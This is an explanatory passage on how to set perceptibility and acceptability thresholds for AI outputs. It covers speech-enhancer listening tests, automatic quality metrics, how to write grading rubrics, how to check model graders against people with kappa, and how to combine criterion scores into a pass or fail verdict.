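The highest perceptibility threshold in the table is more than four times the lowest. Context matters, since people look less closely at a smile they see briefly than at two samples in a booth. In Wesselbaum and colleagues' pictures, the colors of the surrounding teeth also changed how people rated the two in front. But context can't explain the whole spread, because two of the studies used booths and got thresholds of 0.8 and about 2.3. Differences in samples, observers and curve fitting must account for some of it, but the studies differed in too many ways to show how much.

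The distance between noticing a flaw and objecting to it also varies. It was 1.0 in the first study and 0.12 for Schussler and colleagues' dentists. A team therefore can't work out when people will object by adding a standard allowance to the point where they notice the flaw.

*Perceptibility and acceptability thresholds for colour differences in dentistry* (Khashayar, Bain and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the literature and found no consensus on which values to use. Researchers nevertheless use the recommended values widely. *Masking Ability of Monolithic and Layered Zirconia Crowns on Discolored Substrates* (Gasparik, Manziuc and colleagues, 2022) used a five-grade scale based on them, in which a difference between 1.8 and 3.6 is "moderately unacceptable" and one between 3.6 and 5.4 is "clearly unacceptable". A mismatch of 2.7 would be graded "moderately unacceptable", although more than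 half of Schussler and colleagues' patients would have accepted it.

*Color Stability and Surface Roughness of Two Restorative Material–Production Systems* applies the limits of 0.8 and 1.8 to the change in a dental material's color after simulated toothbrushing. Nobody sees the old and new colors side by side in a mouth, so a patient may well overlook a change that would be obvious in a viewing booth.

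Even within one mouth, the acceptability limit of 1.8 suits only some pairs of teeth. Tejada-Casado and colleagues measured the upper front teeth of 30 volunteers. The two central incisors differed by about 0.5 on average, but each differed from the lateral incisor beside it by about 5.7, more than three times the limit. A dentist replacing a central incisor should therefore match it to the other central incisor. Most natural smiles would fail if the limit were applied between a central and a lateral incisor.

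A borrowed threshold is still useful for planning because it suggests which sizes of flaw to test. If a team has no time to run its own test, the lowest published threshold from a comparable setting is the cautious choice, though it leads to more false rejects.

### Four speech enhancers and 92 listeners

Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, studied whether listeners notice a difference between versions of AI-processed speech separately from which version they prefer. They cut 45 recordings of noisy speech to four seconds each, ran them through four enhancers (MP-SENet, MambAttention, MeanFlowSE and StoRM) and evened out the loudness. Pairing the enhancers with one another and with the original clean speech gave ten kinds of pair. They used three pairs for each recording, or 135 comparisons in all. The 92 volunteers took part online,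 reported no hearing impairment and had passed a headphone check.

To test whether listeners noticed a flaw, Jepsen and Jensen used the triangle test, which comes from food tasting. A listener hears three clips, two of them identical, and picks the odd one out. Someone who hears no difference has a one-in-three chance of guessing right. The international standard for the test originally covered food and drink, and ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021) extended it to other products.

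Listeners picked the odd clip in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 69.9%. Some of those answers were lucky guesses. If listeners really hear the difference in a share d of the trials and guess in the rest, then

share correct = d + (1 − d)/3

and d = (0.699 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 55%.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis* (2018), which covers the same test, classes anything above 35% as large. But that figure is the share of people who can tell two products apart, and ASTM advises against pooling repeated answers from the same person. Each of Jepsen and Jensen's listeners did up to 30 trials, so their 55% is a share of trials. It does not show whether about half of the listeners heard nearly every difference or all of them heard about half of the differences.

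Results also varied widely around the average. Listeners found MambAttention and MeanFlowSE the hardest pair to tell apart, with 56% correct, or 34% after correction for guessing. The easiest pair was StoRM and clean speech, with 83% correct, or about 75% after correction. Results for individual recordings varied even more, from 34% correct, which is close to pure guessing, to 100%. Some of this variation is chance, because each comparison had only about 19 answers. Each pair of systems also had its own set of recordings, so the pairs can only be compared roughly.

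In a separate block of trials, listeners heard two clips and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or answered "no preference". Keeping these trials separate was sensible because ASTM warns that picking the odd sample can bias later answers about preference or acceptance. Listeners stated a preference in 68% of these trials.

Listeners generally preferred MambAttention and the clean speech to the other three enhancers, and had no clear favorite among those three. On average they liked MambAttention as much as the clean speech, even though they could tell the two apart more often than by chance. A buyer who required enhanced speech to be indistinguishable from clean speech would reject a system that listeners liked just as much.

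Listeners can notice a difference and still show no overall preference, either because they don't care about it, as with two voices that differ slightly in brightness, or because they disagree about which version is better. Jepsen and Jensen's preference score is the share who chose A minus the share who chose B, so it is zero if everyone answers "no preference" and also if 50% choose each. If nobody cares, the cheaper system will do, but if listeners are split, the product may need a setting that lets them choose. For this reason, Jepsen and Jensen also report how often listeners stated any preference.

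People may also state a preference without hearing a difference. In the triangle test, 70% of answers were correct, which falls to 55% after correcting for guessing, and the 68% is well above that. The two tests are different tasks, so this is only a hint that some listeners chose between clips that sounded the same to them. A tester can check by including a few pairs of identical clips and counting how often listeners claim to prefer one.

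Neither test measures what listeners would accept. A listener can prefer one clip to the other while finding both unusable or both perfectly good. To set an acceptability threshold, the tester has to ask listeners whether the clips are acceptable.

### Automatic metrics as stand-ins for listeners

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers would like to set thresholds on an automatic score instead. PESQ has been the usual score for many years. It compares processed speech with a clean original and estimates the rating listeners would give. If a difference of, say, 0.2 points on PESQ were reliably inaudible, a tester could use it as the perceptibility threshold without running a listening test.

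Jepsen and Jensen checked whether listeners gave more correct answers in the triangle test when the difference in PESQ was larger. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have exactly the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.05. Listeners were about as likely to notice a small PESQ difference as a large one, so the psychometric function for PESQ is nearly flat. A flat curve has no useful threshold, because no score separates the differences people hear from those they don't.

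This result comes from 81 comparisons between four good enhancers. With so few comparisons, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.27, and PESQ may do better when the systems differ more in quality. Some of the other 19 scores did much better in the same test. The best, an automatic estimate of how intelligible the speech is, reached a correlation of 0.62, and a quality score called SCOREQ reached 0.59. SCOREQ also had a correlation of 0.75 with the direction of listeners' preferences.

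ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) describes a method for telephone networks and speech codecs, not speech enhancers, and ITU withdrew it in January 2024 in favor of a newer one. *The PESQetarian* (2024) points out that enhancers can produce distortions that PESQ was not designed to penalize. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) compared enhancers trained with and without a term that rewards high PESQ scores. In one family of models, the term raised the average score on familiar data from 2.91 to 3.73, but in blind comparisons, 12 audio experts generally preferred the models trained without it. A threshold based on one enhancer's PESQ scores may therefore be wrong for an enhancer trained differently.

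Newer metrics predict listeners' ratings without a clean original, but they are often wrong. Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, tested whether six such metrics matched listeners' verdicts on which of two enhancement systems was better, or whether they tied. The best metric differed from the listeners on about 23% of pairs in one dataset and 34% in another. In the second dataset, that metric still had a rank correlation of 0.90 with listeners' ratings of the systems. A metric can put systems in nearly the right order and still often be wrong about whether the gap between two of them matters. *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) describes two teams whose systems did very well on two such metrics but much worse with listeners.

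Calibrating a metric on local listener ratings can help. When Kusunoki and colleagues retrained SCOREQ on 300 rated samples that included the speakers and systems under test, its agreement with listeners in the second dataset rose from 66% to 98%. With unfamiliar speakers and systems, it reached 86%. Another metric, Distill-MOS, reached 99% with familiar speakers and systems but only 44% with unfamiliar ones, worse than before retraining. A team can use a calibrated metric for routine checks between listening tests, but it should run a new listening test when the system changes substantially.

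### A procedure for AI outputs

To find both thresholds for an AI output, a team can proceed as follows.

1. Make graded versions. Take a good output and add more and more of one flaw, from none at all to clearly unacceptable, with several steps where the thresholds are likely to be. For leftover noise, engineers can mix in known amounts, as they did for the "ideal" suppressor in GSM 06.77.
2. Ask two yes-or-no questions about each version: "Do you notice anything wrong?" and "Would this be unacceptable for this use?" It is safer to ask them in separate blocks, so that the first answer does not influence the second. The observers should be people like the eventual users, and they should judge the versions in random order.
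3. Fit a curve to each set of answers. The unflawed version shows how often people raise false alarms, and the worst version shows how often their attention lapses.
4. Choose the percentile. This depends on what an objection costs, so it is a decision for whoever answers for the product.
5. Repeat the test for each context in which people will use the output.

Suppose a company does this for traffic noise in cleaned calls. Half of the listeners notice the noise when it is 30 decibels quieter than the voice, and half object when it is 15 decibels quieter. The objection curve has a β of 0.25 per decibel, so the noise must be another 2.2/0.25, or about 9, decibels quieter before only 10% object. The company might accept noise 15 decibels below the voice for calls between friends, but require 24 decibels for paid consultations so that only 10% object.

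The perceptibility threshold is then a natural choice for the desired level. Once the noise is 30 decibels below the voice, most listeners will not notice a further reduction, so the company can work on something else.

Fixed steps are simple to run but take many answers. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* (Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert, 2018) describes adaptive methods, which use a person's previous answers to choose the next version and so concentrate the trials near the threshold. Adaptive methods suit a team that needs only one point on the curve, but a team that has not yet chosen its percentile needs fixed steps, which show the curve's whole shape.

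Stricter limits also require more people in the test. According to ASTM's tables, a triangle test with a 20% risk of a false alarm needs 39 people to have a 95% chance of catching a difference that 30% of the population can perceive. It needs 325 people to catch a difference that only 10% can perceive, with the same risks.

The flaws in the graded versions must also resemble those the system produces. A suppressor may leave a faint metallic warble instead of steady traffic noise, and people may object to the warble at a much lower level. The company can check for this by playing listeners some real outputs and comparing the share who object with the share the curve predicts. If more people object than predicted, the company needs a new set of versions, and perhaps a different measure.

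### Flaws that people cannot perceive

The procedure works only if people can perceive the flaw. Suppose testers put one, two, four and eight false statements into summaries of a report and show the summaries to readers who have not seen the report. If the false statements are plausible, few readers will notice anything wrong, however many there are. The curve will stay close to the rate of false alarms and never reach 50%. Testers who took this result at face value would conclude that a summary may contain any number of errors.

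Giving readers the report only partly solves the problem, because their answers will then depend on how carefully they check. The number of errors is also a poor measure of the flaw's size, because some errors matter far more than others. For flaws like these, the limit has to be based on the harm an error can do, and someone with access to the source has to look for the errors.

Listeners can also miss errors in enhanced speech. Generative enhancers produce new speech instead of only filtering the original, and they sometimes replace a sound or word with a clear but different one. A listener who never heard the original may rate such a clip highly. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025), which analyzes listening tests from a later URGENT contest, recommends combining listeners' ratings with an automatic check that the individual speech sounds match the original. A clinic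 that buys such an enhancer could use listeners to set the limit for noise, but it would need recordings with known scripts to check whether "fifteen" ever comes out as "fifty".

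## Writing a rubric and testing the graders who use it

A clinic worried about "fifteen" turning into "fifty" can tell its graders to check for that error. A rubric made of such specific instructions suits outputs that can go wrong in many separate ways. It directs graders who have the facts to errors that an ordinary reader would miss.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer complaints. A customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked, and that it was a present for a party on Friday. The shop's policy is to refund broken goods in full within five working days and let customers keep any that cost less than $50. The model drafts a reply, and the shop needs a rubric to decide whether to send it.

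### From "is helpful" to criteria a grader can check

The shop should start by listing what an acceptable reply must do, including things the customer didn't ask for. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions and used them to grade reports by three commercial AI research systems. Between 45% and 50% of the failures were failures either to connect information from several sources or to cover points that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as a treatment's side effects. The customer with the broken kettle asked for a refund, but a sensible reply also explains what to do with the kettle. The list should also include mistakes to avoid, such as promising a replacement by Friday when the shop can't deliver one by then.

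People wrote all of those criteria. One expert drafted them, a second reviewed them and a third made a final check. Sharma and colleagues kept language models out of the drafting because people who only review a model's list may be too easily influenced by it.

Next, the shop sorts the list into items a program can check and items that need judgment. A program can check that the reply quotes the right order number, names the right amount and stays under 150 words. The word limit matters because a checklist tends to reward long answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models write planning briefs for fictional military crises and graded the briefs against 1,257 criteria. The rank correlation between the usual length of a model's briefs and its score was 0.70 without a word limit and 0.26 with a limit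 of 3,000 words.

A grader will probably still have to judge most criteria, because few can be checked by a program. Han and Kim (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026) asked a language model to match 75 criteria for summaries, medical conversations and chat to four simple programs, which looked for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, stray formatting and words shared with the source. The model found no match for any of the 75 criteria. Those four programs were narrow, though, and a shop can write better ones to check facts in its own records.

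Vague wording does harm in the criteria that need judgment. If the shop's first draft says "The reply is helpful," one grader may pass a polite reply that another fails because it gives no date.

A first rewrite might be "The reply solves the customer's problem." This is closer to what the shop wants, but a grader who has only the reply can't see whether it solves the problem.

A second attempt is "The reply offers a refund, says when the money will arrive and explains what to do with the broken kettle." A grader can check the text for all three things, but can't tell from the criterion whether a reply that does only two of them should pass.

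The third rewrite splits it up and fills in the facts:

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Says the shop will refund the full $38 | Offers a voucher or part of the money, or promises only to "look into it" |
| Timing | Gives a date or number of days within five working days | Says "soon", gives a later date or gives none |
| Broken kettle | Says the customer need not return it | Asks for it back or doesn't mention it |

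These criteria meet the six requirements that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set for theirs. Each makes one claim, has a yes-or-no answer, concerns what is on the page, rests on evidence the writer can cite, makes sense without the source documents, and doesn't repeat another criterion.

Because the table is so precise, it fits only one complaint. For thousands of complaints, the shop can write "Offers the refund that the policy allows" and have a program insert the right amount and deadline each time.

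### Yes or no, three levels or ten

Separate yes-or-no verdicts make it easier for different graders to agree on which system is better. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, with three other models as graders. When the graders used a checklist as guidance but gave a single score from 1 to 10, the two that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. The graders also answered yes or no to about 13 criteria per chat, and the score was the share of criteria met. With this method, the two that differed most agreed on the rank of 14 models, and of all 16 after the researchers removed criteria that worked badly.

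The improvement is smaller than it sounds. Even with single scores, the average rank correlation between graders was 0.986, so most disagreements must have been about models ranked next to each other. The removal step also used the same 16 models as the final comparison, which makes perfect agreement easier to reach. No people graded the chats, so the result shows only that the model graders agreed with one another.

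Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the value of a middle level such as "partially satisfied." Sharma and colleagues had experts and model graders choose among "satisfied," "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied." They measured agreement with macro F1, which scores how completely and precisely the grader reproduces the experts' use of each verdict, then averages those scores. Macro F1 rose from between 0.53 and 0.57 to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they counted "partially" as "not." They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating good reports from bad ones any better. But random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.50 with two, so part of the rise comes from having fewer verdicts.

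*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests model graders on AI systems' use of software tools, instead recommends keeping the middle level. When its researchers merged the middle verdicts into the other two, the new ranking of the graders had a correlation of just 0.03 with the old one. However, their merging rule counted every middle verdict as correct, so the graders that chose the middle level most often, including one that chose it in 28% of cases, gained the most.

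No one asked the graders a plain yes-or-no question in either comparison. But both comparisons show that the treatment of "partially" can change the results a great deal, so the shop should decide how to treat it before grading starts. A middle level is worth having if it leads to a different action, such as sending the draft to an employee for editing. If the shop would treat "partially" exactly like a fail, it may as well drop that level.

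On longer ordered scales, model graders often choose a level that is close to the right one but not exact. In *Autorubric*, which describes a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a model grader on 100 invented chatbot conversations. The grader matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. On four ordered criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. The criteria concern different qualities, so the scale alone can't explain the difference. A one-step error affects a pass-fail decision only if it crosses the line between pass and fail.

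Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three scales in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items from six tasks on each scale. The researchers then compared the average human score with the average model score, using a measure of agreement that equals 1 when the scores are identical.

| Scale | All six tasks | News summaries | Open-ended chat |
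|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale performed best overall, but 0–10 did better on chat, and results differed far more between tasks than between scales. Because raters could use fractions on every scale, the study compares ranges of numbers and provides little evidence about how many distinct levels a rubric should have.

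### When pass or fail doesn't work

Some qualities are hard to judge with a yes-or-no question, however carefully it is worded. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to answer 866 questions as a particular kind of writer between 1831 and 1930 would have. For the simpler questions, a model grader compares the answer with a genuine one from the period, without being told which is which. The answer passes if the grader rates it at least as good as the genuine one.

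To find out which questions could be graded pass-fail, Underwood and colleagues gave the grader genuine answers paired with answers they knew to be wrong. If the grader accepted the wrong answer to a question more than 25% of the time, they moved that question to partial credit. That left 520 pass-fail questions, on which the grader accepted about 3% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of valid ones. The other 346 include every question that asks for a longer passage or a line of dialogue, such as what a Quaker periodical might have said about the treatment of Native Americans in the 1860s.

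The partial-credit score comes from comparisons with five to eight reference answers, some genuine and some flawed. First the grader compares the reference answers with one another, and a statistical model gives each one a strength. If two answers have strengths a and b, the chance that the first wins is

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The grader then compares the new answer with every reference, showing each pair in both orders. An answer that beats the weak references and loses to the strong ones gets a strength between theirs, which a second formula converts to a score from 0 to 1. Underwood and colleagues set this formula to give an average genuine answer 0.9.

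The scores match human judgments only loosely, partly because people often disagree with each other. Two people read each of 90 pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted the period better. They agreed with each other on 66.7% of pairs, and the scores agreed with them on 68.9%, where chance would give 50%. The researchers had deliberately included many close pairs.

A shop can run the same test without the benchmark by collecting a few replies that clearly fail each criterion and counting how many the grader passes. A limit of 25% is far too lenient for serious errors, such as a promise the shop can't keep. If the grader misses many of those, the shop should reword the criterion or have a person check it, since partial credit makes no sense for such errors.

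### Writing anchors

An anchor describes what earns a given level, so that graders don't each invent their own meaning for "2 out of 2." Suppose the shop uses three levels for how the reply deals with the party on Friday:

| Level | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Says truthfully whether a new kettle can arrive in time and, if not, offers another way to get one | "We can't deliver by Friday, but our Mill Road branch has one you can collect." |
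| 1 | Says truthfully that a new kettle can't arrive in time, and offers nothing else | "Unfortunately we can't get another kettle to you by Friday." |
| 0 | Ignores the deadline or promises something the shop can't do | "We'll get this sorted as soon as possible." |

The anchors differ in what the reply contains. Anchors such as "excellent," "good" and "poor" would only pass the vagueness on to the grader.

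Examples help model graders a little. When Sharma and colleagues put short examples inside their criteria, agreement with experts rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch showed a model grader five graded answers before it marked students' chemistry work. Its accuracy over 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also reports significant gains from examples and added context, though these depend on the subject and the grader.

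Longer criteria are not necessarily clearer. When Sharma and colleagues also had a language model expand their criteria with qualifications and further examples, agreement with experts fell by 15 to 22 points. They suspect the extra text shifted the meaning and emphasis.

Han and Kim found the criteria on which five model graders disagreed most and had a language model rewrite only those. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. The new wording apparently made the graders' interpretations more alike without bringing them closer to the experts'. Someone who knows what a criterion is for should therefore approve every rewrite, even if the graders agree more afterward.

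### What the official answer contributes

The facts a grader has may matter more than the wording of the criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two language models, each at three settings for how long it reasons, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. Larger and more expensive models gave nearly the same scores.

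Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers.

| What the grader had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by about 7% of full marks. The detailed criteria made no measurable difference when the official answer was provided.

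The 95.6% depends on the answers as well as the graders. If some answers are right and others plainly wrong, any competent grader will give them very different marks, and it will hardly matter who grades them. On the six questions with little or no official guidance, most of them essays, the graders disagreed about as much in absolute terms as on the questions with detailed rubrics. Yet reliability was only 0.466, because they gave every answer nearly the same mark. Reliability was no better on essay questions with detailed rubrics. No human marked the answers, so it's unclear whether they were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart.

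A complaint reply as a whole has no official answer, but parts of it do, because the refund amount, the deadline and the rule about returns are all in the shop's records. A grader that has those records is in much the same position as Lin's graders with the answer key. Without the key, Lin's graders could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could work out for themselves, but mostly could not on questions they could only check against the key. The shop should therefore turn as much as it can into criteria with a factual answer, and give graders the facts.

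For the rest, such as whether an apology fits the complaint, a single example of a good reply would be a poor answer key, because good replies can vary widely. Several acceptable replies of different kinds, along with a few that narrowly fail, give the grader a better idea of the range. Underwood and colleagues similarly collected more than one genuine answer for a tenth of their questions, to measure how much good answers vary. No experiment here shows that such examples restore the reliability Lin's graders lost, so the shop needs to take extra care when comparing these verdicts with people's.

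### Trying the rubric out

Before relying on a grader, the shop should give it a few replies that should obviously pass or fail. Han and Kim wrote five clearly good and five clearly bad items for each of their three datasets, and rejected any grader that scored a bad item above its good counterpart. Lin used blank answer sheets and the official answers as tests. The blank sheets got zero all 432 times, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

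Such extremes catch only serious faults. The shop also needs replies that narrowly fail, such as a warm, fluent one that promises the refund in ten working days instead of five.

A trial run also exposes bad criteria. Malaquias Junior and colleagues started with 12,920 criteria written by a language model and removed about 35% of them. They dropped criteria that every model passed or every model failed, criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, and criteria on which a grader changed its verdict when asked again. This widened the average score gap between models ranked next to each other by 47%.

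All of these filters make sense for ranking models, but only the last one can be used without further thought to decide whether an output is acceptable. Even if every model passes "Does not reveal another customer's address," the shop still needs to know if one later fails. If the best models fail a criterion, they may have a real weakness. If every model fails it, the criterion may be a mistake, or it may describe something customers need that no model yet provides.

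People also change their minds about the criteria once they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues described EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria and writes a program or a grader's prompt to check each one. A person grades some outputs, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades. The researchers found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading helps them decide what their criteria are. They called this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen. For example, an employee at the shop may realize only after grading ten replies that "as per our policy" makes customers angry.

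A rubric that can't be changed after the first draft will miss things, but a team that changes it during the real test can explain away any failure. A reasonable compromise is to revise the rubric freely on a trial set, regrade that set with the final version, then freeze the rubric and test the system on new outputs.

Graders' standards can keep shifting even after that. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers adjusted a model grader to match people's ratings of AI-generated research ideas. In a second round, people rated newly selected ideas 0.29 points higher than those in the first, which looked like an improvement. But the same people also raised their score for an unchanged idea by 0.44 points. After the researchers allowed for that shift, no lasting gain remained. The shop can notice when its graders have become stricter or more generous by slipping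 a few old replies into each new round.

### Comparing a grader with people

Counting how often a model grader agrees with people is a misleading test when nearly all replies are acceptable, because a grader that passes everything will still agree with them most of the time. The error detector that never reported an error had 90% accuracy for the same reason.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept the same overall share of passes and fails:

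kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used kappa to choose their grader. Four trained military planners each gave the same 190 verdicts on briefs. On 26 of them the planners split two against two, which left 164 with a majority. The published percentages imply the following counts for the grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

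| | Planners fail | Planners pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader fails | 83 | 11 | 94 |
| Grader passes | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 108 | 56 | 164 |

The grader agreed with the majority on 128 of 164 verdicts, or 78%. By chance, both would fail an item 38% of the time (94/164 × 108/164) and both would pass it 15% of the time. The unrounded figures add up to 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.54.

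Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues required any grader's kappa with the planners' majority to be at least 0.43, the planners' average kappa with one another. They also required an F1 on failures, which combines recall and precision, of at least 0.80. The grader's F1 was 0.82, which is 2 × 83 / (94 + 108).

Each condition makes up for a weakness in the other. The planners failed two-thirds of the items, so a grader that failed every item would have an F1 of 0.79, just short of the limit, but a kappa of zero.

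The first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the grader is compared with a majority, while each planner is compared with only one other planner. Suppose half of the items deserve a pass, and each of four planners is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Any two planners then have a kappa of 0.36. When at least three of them agree, that majority is right 97% of the time. A grader that is right only 70% of the time has a kappa of 0.37 with the majority, so it meets the first condition although it is worse than every planner. The second condition would reject this grader, because its F1 is only 0.69.

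Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also compared the grader and the planners on equal terms, by setting aside each planner in turn and measuring how well that planner and the grader each agreed with the majority of the other three. The average kappa was 0.46 for the grader and 0.52 for the planner, so the grader was slightly worse than a typical planner at predicting the rest of the panel. *FinTrace* (2026) reports a similar effect for AI systems that carry out financial tasks. On the quality of the final answer, a model grader had a weighted kappa of 0.72 with the averaged human score, while agreement between the people was only 0.57. Averaging cancels out differences in how strictly people mark.

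When experts agree only weakly, matching them proves little, because their verdicts may contain so much noise that a mediocre grader can match them as well as they match one another. Leaving out the 26 split verdicts also removed many of the hardest cases, where help with the pass-fail decision is needed most. The shop should first find out why its own people disagree. A better anchor will help if two employees read "offers another way" differently, but no rewording will make them agree if they simply like different replies.

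An overall kappa also doesn't show where the errors are. Of the 25 items that the grader passed and the planners failed, 13 came from just 42 verdicts about mistakes a brief should avoid. On the most serious mistakes, kappa was only 0.21. This was partly because a "pass" on these items meant the brief had made the mistake, which the planners' notes show caused confusion. The shop can avoid the problem by asking "Does the reply promise a refund larger than the policy allows?" and having a program turn a yes into a fail.

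Two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, failed the entry test with kappas of 0.43 and 0.34. Yet Gemini ranked 16 models almost exactly as the chosen grader did. Both were more lenient than the chosen grader by a roughly constant amount, which does no harm in a ranking but would let more systems pass a fixed mark.

A second grader is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a different kind of model would. Decision models choose among permitted answers and give a probability for each, without writing any text. The paper compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models on 5,003 verdicts that had human labels. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, and each decision model was significantly less accurate than the language models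 in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

But the two kinds of model tended to make the same mistakes. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Using a decision model for the easy cases and a language model for the doubtful ones saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader in the same price class.

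Missing anchors may explain some of these shared errors. On essays by learners of English, people gave one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while Jev and the standard language models did so at most about 4% of the time. The graders had descriptions of the levels but no sample essays, so they may have lacked conventions that the human raters had learned. The Decider worked from the same descriptions and was about as accurate as a human rater, which counts against this explanation, although its training on other human ratings may have helped. Nobody has yet rerun the test with a sample essay for each level. Until then, a shop whose graders all reject a reply that its employees like should check the anchors before concluding that the employees are wrong.

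## Combining several scores into one verdict

Even if its graders agree on every criterion, the shop still has to use several results to decide whether to send each reply. Suppose the model drafts two replies about the cracked kettle, each 100 words long. Graders score both from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and tone, and mark each error as minor, major or critical according to how much harm it could do.

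Reply A is warm and thorough, and it states the refund, deadline and returns rule correctly. But it promises a new kettle by Friday, which the shop can't deliver, so a customer who relies on that promise will go to the party without a present. Reply B makes no false promises, but it is rude. It never apologizes and tells the customer to read the policy next time.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone | Minor errors | Major errors | Critical errors |
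|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reply B | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

### Four rules and two replies

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights w sum to 1, and the reply passes if

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ ≥ pass mark

With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for tone, reply A gets 3.5 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 8.3 and reply B gets 5.0 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 8.0. If the pass mark is 7, both pass, because each reply's strengths offset its weaknesses.

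A floor is a minimum for one criterion that high scores elsewhere can't make up for. With a floor f on every criterion, the reply passes if

sᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every criterion i

If each floor is 5, reply A passes and reply B fails on tone.

Penalty points ignore the scores and count the errors. With the usual weights for severity, the reply passes if

100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / words ≤ limit

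Reply A has 25 points per 100 words and reply B has 13. With a limit of 10, both fail.

A critical-error rule looks only at the worst kind of error, and the reply passes if

number of critical errors = 0

Reply A fails and reply B passes.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Pass | Pass |
| Floor on each criterion | Pass | Fail |
| Penalty points | Fail | Fail |
| Critical-error rule | Fail | Pass |

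An average is reasonable when a person will edit the output, since an editor can quickly fix one weak part of a good draft. Floors suit qualities that people need at the same time, such as clear speech and a quiet background on a phone call. Penalty points work best for long texts that someone will correct, because small errors add up and the total gives a rough idea of how much correction the text needs.

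A critical-error rule is for harmful errors that the reader can neither spot nor undo, such as a wrong dose. Under this rule, a single judgment about severity decides the verdict, so graders need a short, definite list of what counts as critical.

The shop can also combine the rules. It might reject any reply with a false promise, require at least 5 for tone, and use the average for everything else. Both replies would then fail, which is probably what the shop wants.

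### How MQM scores a translation

The most developed penalty system comes from translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) dates from 2014, and buyers and researchers use it for the work of both people and machines. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out its current version. An evaluator marks each error in the text and records its type, such as accuracy, terminology or style, and its severity:

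| Severity | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how useful or clear the text is | 1 |
| Major | Seriously affects understanding or use | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | 25 |

Then

score = 100 − 100 × points / words

and the text passes if its score reaches the buyer's threshold. A buyer who accepts ten minor errors or two major ones per 1,000 words needs a score of 99. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translations might require 99.5, while 97.2 might do for technical help that users write for each other.

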